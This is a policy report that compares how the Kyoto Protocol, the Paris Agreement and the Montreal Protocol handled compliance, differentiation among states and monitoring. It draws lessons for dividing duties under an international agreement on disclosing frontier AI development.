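Croatia's case was a dispute about whether differentiation granted under one agreement carried over to the next. The 1992 convention allowed some flexibility to countries leaving central planning, and in 2006 its parties used this provision to let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions. Nobody had settled whether the concession also applied under the Kyoto Protocol, which led to years of argument. Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its Kyoto limit. With a target of 95 per cent over five years, this would have given it about 16.6 million extra tonnes (3.5 × 0.95 × 5). The enforcement branch held that the concession applied under the convention but not under the Protocol. Croatia appealed, then withdrew the appeal in 2011 and accepted the lower limit.

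Some of the other cases also concerned paperwork. Canada's 2008 case was about a delay in setting up its electronic registry of allowances, and the branch dropped the case once the registry was working. A second Ukrainian case, described in Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*, began in 2016 because Ukraine had not produced the final report needed to show that it had met its target. The branch closed that case in September 2017.

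The five countries with faulty national systems all regained their trading rights within eleven months. Suspension probably helped, at least for Ukraine, Romania and Bulgaria, which had large surpluses of allowances to sell. But public embarrassment and technical advice also promoted compliance, and the cases do not show which of the three mattered most. An AI agreement could use suspension to enforce disclosure only if the agreement gave states something they would miss, such as other countries' test results.

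### Did countries comply, and did the Protocol cause it?

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment*, used the final figures for 2008–2012 to compare each country's emissions with its limit. Of the 36 countries that took part throughout, 27 stayed within their limits without using the carbon markets. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) covered their excess through the markets, so all 36 complied and the 1.3 rule was never needed for that period.

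The group beat its combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but most of the margin had little to do with climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the surplus allowances that former Eastern-bloc countries held after their industries collapsed. Generous accounting for forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion. The group would still have met its target if only one of these had been absent, but without both it would have missed by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year.

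Full compliance does not show that the Protocol reduced emissions. If traffic on a road never moves faster than 40 kilometres an hour, every driver obeys a limit of 60, but the limit has no effect. Comparing emissions with the target shows whether a state complied, but measuring the Protocol's effect requires comparing them with what would have happened without it, which researchers can only estimate.

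The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr made such an estimate in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Governments that expected an easy reduction may have been more willing to accept a target, which could bias a simple comparison of countries with and without targets. To reduce this bias, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets. Membership suggests a general willingness to join international agreements but should have little direct effect on emissions.

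By one estimate, having an emissions target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making the goods it imports. This was because countries with targets imported more carbon-intensive goods. Compliance figures leave out this effect, called carbon leakage, because each country reports only what it emits at home.

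Nada Maamoun (2019) also estimated that emissions fell by about 7 per cent, but Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little evidence of any reduction among the largest emitters with targets. Both studies compared countries with targets to a weighted mix of countries without them, chosen so that the mix's emissions had followed a similar path beforehand. The results depend on which countries are in the mix and on when the Protocol is assumed to have started influencing governments, which could have been as early as its adoption in 1997 or as late as 2008.

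The same distinction would apply to a disclosure agreement for AI. A state could report every large training run on time without making any of them safer, and a perfect reporting record would not show whether the reports had changed what developers did.

### Common reporting with flexibility under Paris

Under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, both developed and developing countries submit a biennial transparency report containing their emission inventory and an account of their progress. The report usually also covers adaptation and financial support. Experts review it, and other governments then question the country in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress".

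The flexibility for developing countries applies to particular rules. For example, they can report on as few as three greenhouse gases instead of seven, and their inventories can cover fewer past years. A government decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility, and reviewers may not challenge its decision. But it must identify each rule it is relaxing, explain what prevents it from meeting the standard and estimate when it will improve. The least developed countries and small island states can decide whether to submit these reports at all.

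In the first round, 47 of 66 developing countries used the flexibility, according to VTC News' *COP30 đánh dấu bước tiến lớn trong minh bạch khí hậu*. The other 19 reported under the standard rules, although a fixed list like the convention's annexes would have excused them too. Self-selection let stronger governments do more and required those that needed help to identify their gaps. It also relies on honesty, since a government could hide an inconvenient figure by claiming that it lacked the capacity to report it.

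### A committee without penalties

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement created a committee to encourage compliance. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee as non-adversarial and non-punitive. It has 12 members, two from each of the UN's five regional groups and one each from the small island states and the least developed countries. Unlike Kyoto's enforcement branch, it deals with all parties, rich or poor.

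The committee takes up a case automatically when a party has no climate plan in the public registry, fails to submit a mandatory report or misses the questioning session. Developed countries can also face a case if they fail to submit required information about future climate finance. A party can refer itself, but one government cannot bring a case against another. The committee does not judge whether a plan is ambitious enough or whether the party has achieved it.

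The committee can discuss "significant and persistent" inconsistencies between a party's report and the rules only with that party's consent. When it met in July 2026, it had not yet settled what "significant and persistent" means, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). It can respond by talking with the government, helping it find money or expertise, recommending an action plan, or publishing a finding of fact.

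Members disagree even about which countries the finance duty binds. Some think a party is a developed country if it calls itself one in its own report, which would let a rich country escape the duty by describing itself differently. Others would use Annex II of the 1992 convention, which would make the duty depend on a decades-old list.

Naming parties is the strongest pressure the committee has used so far. In July 2026 it noted that 12 parties had not submitted a plan or report and had ignored its reminders, and its members disagreed about whether to name them. By the time of its annual report, only three such parties remained. UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs* reported that the committee named them as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. The committee also invited them to a meeting in early 2027. The first two are among the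 least developed countries, so their transparency reports were optional, but all three had to submit a climate plan.

Nine of the 12 submitted something or replied within a few months. The threat of being named may have prompted them, but repeated letters, offers of help and the approach of COP31 could also explain these responses.

### Who submitted reports, and who was late

The first transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024, and the table shows the position on 10 July 2026. There are 75 least developed countries and small island states (all 194 parties minus the 119 in the other group).

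| Group | Parties | Had submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries and small island states (optional) | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| All other parties (mandatory) | 119 | 105 | 88% |
| All parties | 194 | 133 | 69% |

In September 2025, 37 countries still owed at least one mandatory report, according to EnviroNews Nigeria (2025). By July 2026 the number had fallen to 14. Most governments that were required to report eventually did, even without penalties. They reported at a higher rate than countries that could choose whether to report, but this does not prove that the requirement made the difference, because the countries with a choice also have the fewest staff to prepare a report.

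By the end of October 2026 the total had reached 137 parties, covering about 85 per cent of global emissions (WAM, *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches*, 2026). The share of emissions is higher than the share of parties because most of the missing parties emit little. A similar weighting, by share of frontier development, is useful for AI, since a disclosure agreement with 150 members but without the United States or China would miss most of that development.

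Governments were later with their climate plans than with their reports. The third round of plans was due in February 2025, and most governments missed the deadline. By July 2026, 149 parties had submitted a new plan and 45 had not. The UNFCCC found that all 194 still had a plan in force, because older plans often run to 2030. According to UA.News, about 30 states, including Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina, still had no new plan when the committee published its annual report.

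The later stages of checking are slower. By July 2026 experts had conducted 84 reviews, but only 49 parties had attended a questioning session. Another 37 were due to attend the next round, which would leave 108 parties still to be questioned. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, and many governments will submit theirs before other countries have questioned them about the first. The committee has urged governments to provide enough funding for the reviews.

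Good reporting can also show that countries' plans fall short. The latest plans would cut global emissions by only 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, according to UA.News' *UN estimates climate-plan emissions cuts at 6% by 2035*. Scientists estimate that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of 60 per cent from 2019 levels. The Paris system exposed this gap, but the committee cannot make any government close it.

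### Leaving the treaty

A state can avoid either system by leaving. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 with a target of 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but its emissions rose. It was emitting roughly 700 million tonnes a year against an allowance of about 560 million, so it was heading for an excess of about 700 million tonnes over five years. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying allowances to cover the gap would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. If Canada had not covered the gap, the 1.3 rule would have taken about 910 million tonnes from its next allowance.

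Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect after the required year, in mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended and long before anyone could calculate a final excess. Canada paid no penalty. It is also missing from the perfect record that Shishlov and colleagues found, because they counted only the 36 countries that took part throughout. They estimate that the group's annual surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller if Canada and the United States had participated.

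Canada may not have left because of the penalty. Its government also objected that the Protocol left out the United States and China, and the penalty had little practical effect because Canada could refuse another target. But an enforcement procedure that applies only to members is weakest against the governments with most to lose from it, since they can leave. Economists who work on the theory of self-enforcing agreements study the separate problem of whether a treaty can be designed so that states prefer to stay.

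The United States left the Paris Agreement twice, even though it faced no penalties under it. President Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement barred any party from giving notice in its first three years and then required a year's wait, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. President Biden rejoined within months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and that withdrawal took effect a year later. Soft enforcement may keep some reluctant governments in an agreement, but it could not keep in a government that objected to the agreement itself.

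When a state leaves the agreement, its reporting duties under it end and its plan no longer counts towards the collective effort. The UN's estimate of future emissions included the United States last year but does not this year. UNFCCC also records the committee's concern that the public registry was labelling as "active" some plans from countries no longer in the agreement.

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention as well. Under Article 25, withdrawal takes effect no earlier than a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027. Until then the convention still requires it to publish emission inventories, but the government had already missed the deadline for its annual inventory for the first time in April 2025. The figures became public the following month only because the Environmental Defense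 Fund, an American campaign group, obtained them through a freedom of information request.

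## What did the ozone treaty do differently?

The United States refused Kyoto's targets and has left the Paris Agreement twice, but in March 1988 its Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. This 1987 treaty limits chemicals that destroy the layer of ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Every UN member state has joined the treaty.

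The Protocol also resembles the AI case more closely than the climate treaties do. Almost every household and business causes carbon dioxide emissions, but in the 1980s a small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter. A government could therefore control CFCs largely by regulating a few factories.

### A ten-year delay

The original *Article 5*, in the UN Environment Programme's edition of the treaty, let developing countries meet each limit ten years late if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, weighted by how much ozone each substance destroys. The United States consumed more than 1 kilogram per person at the time.

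Suppose a developing country of 50 million people used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which has an ozone-depletion weight of 1. That is 0.2 kilograms per person, below the threshold of 0.3, so the country qualified for the delay. The threshold was also a cap, so the country could expand to at most 15,000 tonnes during the delay. Its later cuts started from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or from the cap, whichever was lower. A government could gain a looser limit by letting consumption rise in those three years, but only up to the cap.

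The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs. In London in 1990, the parties agreed that these countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, which gave developing countries until 2010. Industrialised countries then moved their deadline forward to the start of 1996, while developing countries kept theirs, so the gap grew from 10 years to 14. Since 2010 the limit has been zero for every country, apart from small exemptions.

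The parties repeated this approach for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less harmful chemicals that first replaced CFCs. Under UNEP's amended text, developing countries had to freeze HCFC use in 2013 and must end it in 2030, ten years after industrialised countries, except for a small amount allowed until 2040, mainly to service old equipment.

### The Multilateral Fund

The 1987 treaty promised developing countries help with substitutes but no particular sum, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrialised and developing countries each have seven of the 14 seats on the committee that approves the spending.

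The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund has granted $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. That is roughly $130 million a year since 1991. The Fund's budget was between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023, but it is $965 million for 2024–2026, when the Fund must pay for work on two families of chemicals at once. The parties scheduled talks in November 2026 on the next budget, according to IISD.

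As in the climate convention, developing countries' performance depends on whether they receive funding. But the Protocol has a procedure for testing claims that the help was inadequate. A country that cannot comply for this reason can notify the secretariat, and the parties must consider its claim at their next meeting. Until they decide, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

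### Trade with countries outside the treaty

*Article 4*, in UNEP's amended text, required parties to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing those products from non-parties. They considered banning goods made with, but not containing, CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

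The bans depend on a country's conduct as well as its membership. A non-party can keep trading if the parties find that it obeys the limits and has submitted data to show it. A state that joins the Protocol but rejects a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment covers.

This threat grows with membership. If ten countries belong to a treaty, an outsider can trade with all the others, but if 150 belong, the outsider loses most of its suppliers and customers. Nobody can say exactly how many countries joined because of the bans, since the Fund began at about the same time. China and India had known about the bans since 1987 but waited for the Fund's money before joining.

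### Help first, with suspension in reserve

A case under the non-compliance procedure in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) can start when one government raises concerns about another, the secretariat notices a problem in the data, or a government reports its own failure. A committee of ten governments looks for the causes and recommends a response, and the full meeting of the parties decides. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation.

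UNEP's *Annex V* lists the possible responses to non-compliance, starting with technical and financial help, then formal cautions, and finally suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive money from the Fund. Suspension takes away rights that a country already has, whereas Kyoto's main penalty was deducted from a future allowance that the country could refuse.

In 1995, Russia reported that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties supported international funding to close its factories but also called for limits on its CFC exports. Russia objected to the limits, but it ended production around the end of 2000 with foreign funding. The parties later adopted a general rule (*Article 4A* in UNEP's edition) that a country that misses its deadline for ending production must stop exporting used and recycled stocks, except to have them destroyed.

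### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1974 chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. The next year DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were a health hazard, but it also campaigned against regulation. According to an OECD history, the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978. DuPont cut back its research into substitutes around 1980, when further American rules seemed unlikely.

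In September 1986, a year before the Montreal conference, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. It said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. They would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily. DuPont still resisted a complete ban. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. A panel led by NASA then reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within three weeks of the chairman's statement DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

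Some historians attribute the change to the science. This explanation fits the 1988 announcement, but not the support for limits in 1986, when researchers had not yet established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

Others emphasise profit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation suited DuPont's commercial strategy. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while substitutes would be harder for smaller rivals to make. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), disputes the popular version of this account, in which DuPont already had substitutes ready. DuPont had candidates, but they still needed years of toxicity tests and factory design.

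Fear of American regulation better explains the timing in 1986. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to make it act on CFCs, and a settlement committed the agency to a timetable. Rules for the United States alone would have put DuPont at a disadvantage to its European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too. The prospect of selling substitutes made the treaty easier for DuPont to accept. The 1988 findings then made continued CFC production hard to defend.

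### The CFC-11 investigation

The Protocol relies on governments to report their own production and trade. According to those reports, the world had made almost no CFC-11 since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) checked this against air samples from remote stations. CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, so without new emissions its concentration should fall at a predictable rate. A slower fall would indicate new emissions.

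From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, but from 2015 to 2017 it fell by only 1.0 a year. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation could have made the increase look up to twice as large as it was. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, and simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce this.

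The samples also indicated roughly where the emissions came from. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Old insulating foam still leaks CFC-11, but its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years to explain the figures, so new, unreported production was more likely.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The study used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which measure the air often enough to catch individual plumes of pollution. It combined their readings with simulations of the wind to estimate where each plume had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in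 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The study could not locate the rest of the global increase because much of the world has no suitable stations nearby.

Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers and accused 18 companies of trading in or using CFC-11. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the dispute that followed at a July 2018 meeting. China called the accusations baseless. Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if recipient countries were still producing CFC-11. By November, China had acknowledged that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

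The Chinese government reported in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) that inspectors visited 1,172 firms, fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, and destroyed three illegal factories, one hidden behind a seafood workshop. They found finished CFC-11 at only two sites, which together held 43 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the estimated increase. EIA's later briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, objected that Chinese enforcement data still did not explain the scale of the emissions.

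Emissions nevertheless fell quickly. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, published by NOAA, the American agency that employs Montzka. The inspections probably contributed, but measurements of related chemicals suggest that production had begun to fall in 2017 or 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the inspectors came.

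The parties imposed no penalty. In *Decision XXXI/3* (UNEP), they did not name China, but they asked any party that found it had exceeded its limit to explain why, and they requested a study of gaps in atmospheric monitoring. Progress on those gaps has been slow. The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee did not decide to pilot projects to improve monitoring until July 2026, according to the Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

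A government can unknowingly submit a false report if companies hide their production from it. A disclosure agreement for AI would have the same weakness, and a secret training run releases no distinctive gas for other countries to measure.

### Kigali's four schedules

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs under the same treaty. This made the Protocol a climate agreement too, with four timetables instead of two. The figures below, from the amended Article 5 and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*, are percentages of a baseline. Both industrialised groups calculate the baseline from 2011–2013, the first developing-country group from 2020–2022, and the second from 2024–2026.

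| Group | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

The last group includes some of the world's richest countries. Its members argued that they needed more time because air conditioning is essential in very hot places and the alternatives were less proven there. The parties therefore considered need for the chemical as well as income, and they also allowed an exemption for high temperatures. The Fund continues to pay for the transition. According to UNDP (2026), it approved $21.7 million for Brazil's plan to reduce its HFC use to 12 per cent below its baseline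 by 2032. Brazil's timetable requires a 10 per cent cut.

The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American manufacturers that had developed replacements for HFCs. Senators also voted 96–0 for a declaration that China is not a developing country. They objected to China's status as strongly as they had at the time of Kyoto, but China now had its own binding timetable, and the objection did not stop ratification.

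### Temporary leniency and permanent differences

Kyoto set no date on which developing countries would take on targets. American senators could therefore see the exemption as a permanent advantage for foreign competitors. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries' industries a similar advantage, but with a known end date.

A deadline also limits the damage from an outdated list of developing countries. South Korea and Singapore still count as developing countries under the Protocol, and they remain outside Annex I of the climate convention. But the Protocol's concession on CFCs expired in 2010, so their status no longer entitles them to use these chemicals. The climate convention's lighter duties have no end date.

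A delay works when every country will eventually have the same task. It would suit a duty to report serious AI incidents but would be of little use for a duty to report large training runs, because a country without a frontier developer will have nothing to report however long it waits.

The Protocol's deadlines were realistic because substitutes were available or within reach. Refrigerators work with other coolants, so governments could ban CFCs without asking people to give up refrigeration, and the chemical companies could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels have many more uses, and the companies that extract them cannot easily switch to selling wind or solar power.

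Even for CFCs, the price of the substitute mattered. Yang reports that EIA attributes the illegal trade in China to stricter building standards and the start of the HCFC phase-out around 2013, which made the legal foam-making chemicals more expensive. Some small manufacturers then went back to CFC-11.

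## On what basis could AI duties be divided among states?

An agreement on frontier AI could divide duties according to what a country's developers have built in the past, what they are building now, how well its government can regulate those developers, or how rich the country is. The Montreal Protocol used consumption of the controlled chemicals, a measure closely related to the problem, to decide which developing countries could delay compliance. The climate convention used fixed lists of countries, which soon stopped matching either emissions or wealth.

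### Past contribution

The simplest measure of past contribution is the number of leading models built by each country's developers. Stanford HAI's annual counts of notable models for 2023 to 2025 add up to 151 for the United States, 60 for China, 12 for France and 3 for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its country rankings list none for India or Kenya. The totals are rough because each year's count comes from a different snapshot of a growing database, but duties based on them would clearly fall most heavily on the United States, followed at some distance by China.

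Adding up training compute instead of models would give little weight to earlier years. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If total training compute grew fourfold a year, the latest year would account for 75 per cent of all training compute to date. By contrast, the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 were about 2 per cent of the total since 1850.

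A country that stopped emitting today would also still be contributing to warming, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. Much of what British factories emitted in 1900 is still there. But if a developer withdraws an AI model and deletes every copy, that model can do no further harm. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, adds almost nothing to present risks, because far better models are now free.

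Some effects of AI development are long-lasting. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can recall them. A dangerous model released this way would be a permanent hazard, like a pollutant that never decays. But published weights also help countries that have no developers of their own. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public goods, and cites models from China and Switzerland as examples of useful openness. A rule that gave states more duties because their developers had published weights would penalise both countries for something that many poorer states want from them.

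The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) bases its case for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) on another kind of debt. The Forum, a coalition of campaign groups from the global South, wants to redress "the long term consequences of extractivism in the digital economy", by which it means that technology companies have taken labour, knowledge and natural resources from poorer countries on bad terms. For example, Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Companies or governments could repay such a debt through wages, taxes or aid, but not by telling Kenya's government about a new training run.

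Two common objections to historical responsibility for climate change are that people who burned coal in 1900 did not know it would warm the planet, and that they are now dead. Both are weaker for AI. Several leading AI developers have warned of serious risks from the technology while building it, and because the relevant history is about 15 years long rather than 170, many of the people responsible still run the companies. But blame is only useful for dividing duties if there is lasting damage to attribute, and so far AI has caused little that compares with a century of emissions. Past contribution is therefore a better argument for requiring states to send money than for requiring them to disclose information.

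### Present development

One option is to place heavier duties on states where developers are now building frontier models. These states can obtain information about the models' risks, while others have nothing comparable to disclose. The climate equivalent is to base duties on current emissions. However, almost every country emits carbon dioxide, while most have no frontier developer, so this approach comes closer to dividing states into two groups than to ranking them.

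The choice of measure matters most for China. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, compare countries by private investment and number of data centres. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites the think tank RAND's analysis of visits to the websites of major language models. The table lists these figures beside the counts of models and computing power.

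| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 (United Nations panel) | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Data centres (Cai and Guan) | 4,438 | 369 | 8% |
| Visits to language-model websites, August 2025 (Lean) | 93% | 6% | 6% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Cai and Guan) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 4% |

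China is a close second to the United States in number of models but far behind in private investment, a measure that leaves out state funding, which is important in China. Website visits leave out models that people download and run themselves, as many do with Chinese models. Data-centre counts ignore the size of each site, and would rank Germany and the United Kingdom, with about 500 each, above China. A government that wanted lighter duties could argue for whichever measure suited it, so the agreement would have to specify one.

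Training compute is the most practical basis, because it measures individual models rather than national industries. For ordinary language models, researchers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The UAE's Falcon 180B, which a government institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024. France would therefore have heavier duties under the EU's threshold, but not under Stauffacher's proposed threshold of at least 10²⁶, unless a French developer has since trained a much larger model.

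A state's current AI development can also change quickly. Stanford HAI counted eight notable French models in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025, while South Korea went from one in 2024 to five in 2025. A list of frontier states drawn up in 2023 would already need revision. Updating it would be much easier if states joined or left automatically when their developers crossed the threshold. The agreement would also need a rule for deciding which state is responsible for a developer that works in several countries.

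### Capacity to regulate

Some international duties already depend on what a state can do. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) point to economic and social rights, such as the right to health care, which poorer states may realise progressively. They treat the climate principle, which refers to "respective capabilities", as a major example of the same idea.

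For AI, Cai and Guan propose five components of capacity: infrastructure, research, capital, skilled people, and institutions that can make and enforce rules. Most of these describe the ability to build or use AI. Disclosure depends mainly on skilled people and institutions, because a government needs a law that requires developers to report and staff who understand the reports.

The United States has far more technical expertise than most countries, but the voluntary testing arrangement in its executive order of June 2026 gives the government little power to compel developers. China has binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). France can rely on the EU's AI Act, although the European Commission, not the French government, supervises general-purpose models. Kenya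 has a data protection authority and was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but has far fewer specialists than the other founding members.

Cai and Guan place most African Union members in a "development-first" category. They group India and the UAE together as "sovereignty-shaping" states, which want technological and regulatory autonomy and have some means of achieving it. The UAE's income per person is more than 18 times India's, so regulatory capacity and wealth do not always go together.

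Capacity is a risky basis for dividing duties because a government partly controls its own capacity. A country cannot easily pretend to be poor, but it can choose not to pass the laws it would need to regulate AI. If weak legal powers earned lighter duties, the United States could reduce its obligations by keeping its AI oversight voluntary. An agreement could avoid this by offering help and extra time to states that lack staff or money, while requiring every state developing frontier AI to give itself the necessary legal powers.

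### Income

Income is the easiest of the four bases to measure. World Bank figures for output per person in 2024 are about $85,000 for the United States, $50,000 for the UAE, $46,000 for France, $13,000 for China, $2,700 for India and $2,200 for Kenya. If duties were divided by income, the first three would have heavier duties, as would Norway and Luxembourg. China would have lighter duties, at least for now, because it was just below the World Bank's high-income threshold in the July 2025 classification.

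In the climate treaties, high-income countries were mostly the ones with high past emissions. Income is much less closely linked to frontier AI development. If a duty to disclose frontier training runs depended on income, it would yield no disclosures from Norway and would exempt China, which conducts such runs.

Income is more useful for deciding who pays, but the result depends on whether the agreement uses income per person or total national income. The UN's regular budget starts from each country's share of world income and gives poorer countries a discount. For 2025–2027, it assigns 22 per cent to the United States and 20 per cent to China. China would be the second-largest contributor to a fund for AI regulators that used this scale, whereas its financial contributions under the climate treaties are voluntary.

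### Six states under the four tests

The table places the six countries where the evidence suggests they belong. The capacity column depends most on judgement, because capacity has no agreed measure.

| State | Past contribution | Present development | Capacity to regulate | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Heavier | Heavier | Heavier | Heavier |
| China | Heavier | Heavier | Heavier | Middle |
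| France | Middle | Depends on the threshold | Heavier, through the EU | Heavier |
| UAE | Lighter | Lighter for now | Middle | Heavier |
| India | Lighter | Lighter for now | Middle | Lighter |
| Kenya | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter |

The United States would have heavier duties and Kenya lighter ones whichever test applies. The dispute would be about the countries in between. A test based on present AI development would put heavier duties on China than on the UAE, while a test based on income would do the opposite.

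An agreement can use different tests for different duties. The climate convention has one list of states that must limit emissions and another of states that must provide funding. Under an AI agreement, states where frontier models are now being developed could report on them, higher-income states could contribute to a fund, and states with less capacity could get extra time to meet duties that every state shares. China would then report because its developers build frontier models, without first having to agree that it is a developed country.

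### How a compute threshold ages

A threshold based on training compute becomes outdated as developers improve the design of their models and the quality of their training data, because a later model then needs far less compute to match an earlier one.

Suppose a model today needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. This reaches 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the same drop takes log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.3 years.

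| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year (FLOP) | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range was five to 14 months, and the fast end implies slightly more than a fivefold fall each year. A sixfold rate is therefore pessimistic by that estimate, but not absurd.

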